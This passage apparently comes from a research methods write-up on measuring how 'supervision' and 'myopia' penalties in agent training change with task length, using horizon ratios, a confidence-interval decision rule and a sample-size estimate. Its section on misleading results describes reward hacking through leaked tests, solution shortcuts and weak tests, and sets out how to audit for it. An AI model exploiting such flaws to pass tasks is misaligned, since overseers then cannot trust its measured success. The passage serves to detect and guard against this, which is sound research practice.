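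The researchers should publish their decision rule before training. The rule should use the ratio of the two agents' horizons, calculated once at a high success rate and once at a low one. It can't use the raw gap in success rates, because that gap changes with task length even when the per-step deficit is constant.

In the earlier example, the agents with per-step success rates of 0.99 and 0.98 have a horizon ratio of 2 at any task success rate. They fall to 20% success at 160 and 80 steps. Suppose the first agent was trained with outcome RL and the second with SFT, and only the length at which the SFT agent falls to 20% changes.

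| SFT agent falls to 20% at | Horizon ratio at 80% success | Horizon ratio at 20% success | Change in ratio | Supervision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 steps | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 | Grows |
| 80 steps | 2 | 2 | × 1 | Constant per step |
| 107 steps | 2 | 1.5 | × 0.75 | Shrinks |

The rule also needs a margin for changes too small to matter, such as 0.8 to 1.25. The penalty counts as growing if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in ratio lies above 1.25, shrinking if it all lies below 0.8, and constant if it all lies within the margin. Any other result leaves the question open, so a small study that finds no significant change would not count as evidence that the penalty is constant.

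This rule needs at least 784 tasks. If the SFT agent in the first row of the table kept the same average per-step rate from 53 steps to 80, it would solve about 9% of 80-step tasks instead of 20%. The calculation is based on a difference of about that size (11 points), and ruling out smaller changes would take more data. Researchers should run a pilot study to find lengths at which both agents solve some tasks and fail others.

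The same rule works for the myopia penalty, with the summed-reward agent in place of the outcome-RL agent and the myopic agent in place of the SFT agent.

### How the test could mislead

Undertrained RL can hide a growing penalty, because agents may learn long tasks last. Researchers should tune every method with equal effort and plot scores on short and long tasks throughout training. If the long-task score is still rising when the training budget runs out, the result applies only to that budget.

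The supervised copy can be undertrained too. On tasks involving several apps, Ma and colleagues' smallest model scored 17.8% before training, 19.9% after SFT and 66.3% after ordinary outcome RL. The 46-point gap between SFT and RL may overstate the supervision penalty, because an SFT agent that barely improves on the untrained model may have had poor recordings or too little training.

Reward hacking can make the supervision penalty look larger, especially if long tasks offer more ways to cheat. Researchers should check generated tasks for ways to cheat before training. When Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 generated tasks, it rejected 5,847 in the first round, for reasons that included leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution and tests too weak to show that the agent had reached the goal. After training, reviewers who don't know which method produced each attempt should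 check a sample of successful attempts at each task length for hacks, and the researchers should report the penalty with and without the hacks.

An agent trained with outcome RL may also outperform the others just by taking more turns, as T1 may have done on the shorter terminal tasks. Testing every agent under several stated turn limits would show whether its lead remains when all agents get the same number of turns. The researchers should also report token use, because an agent can do more work within each turn.
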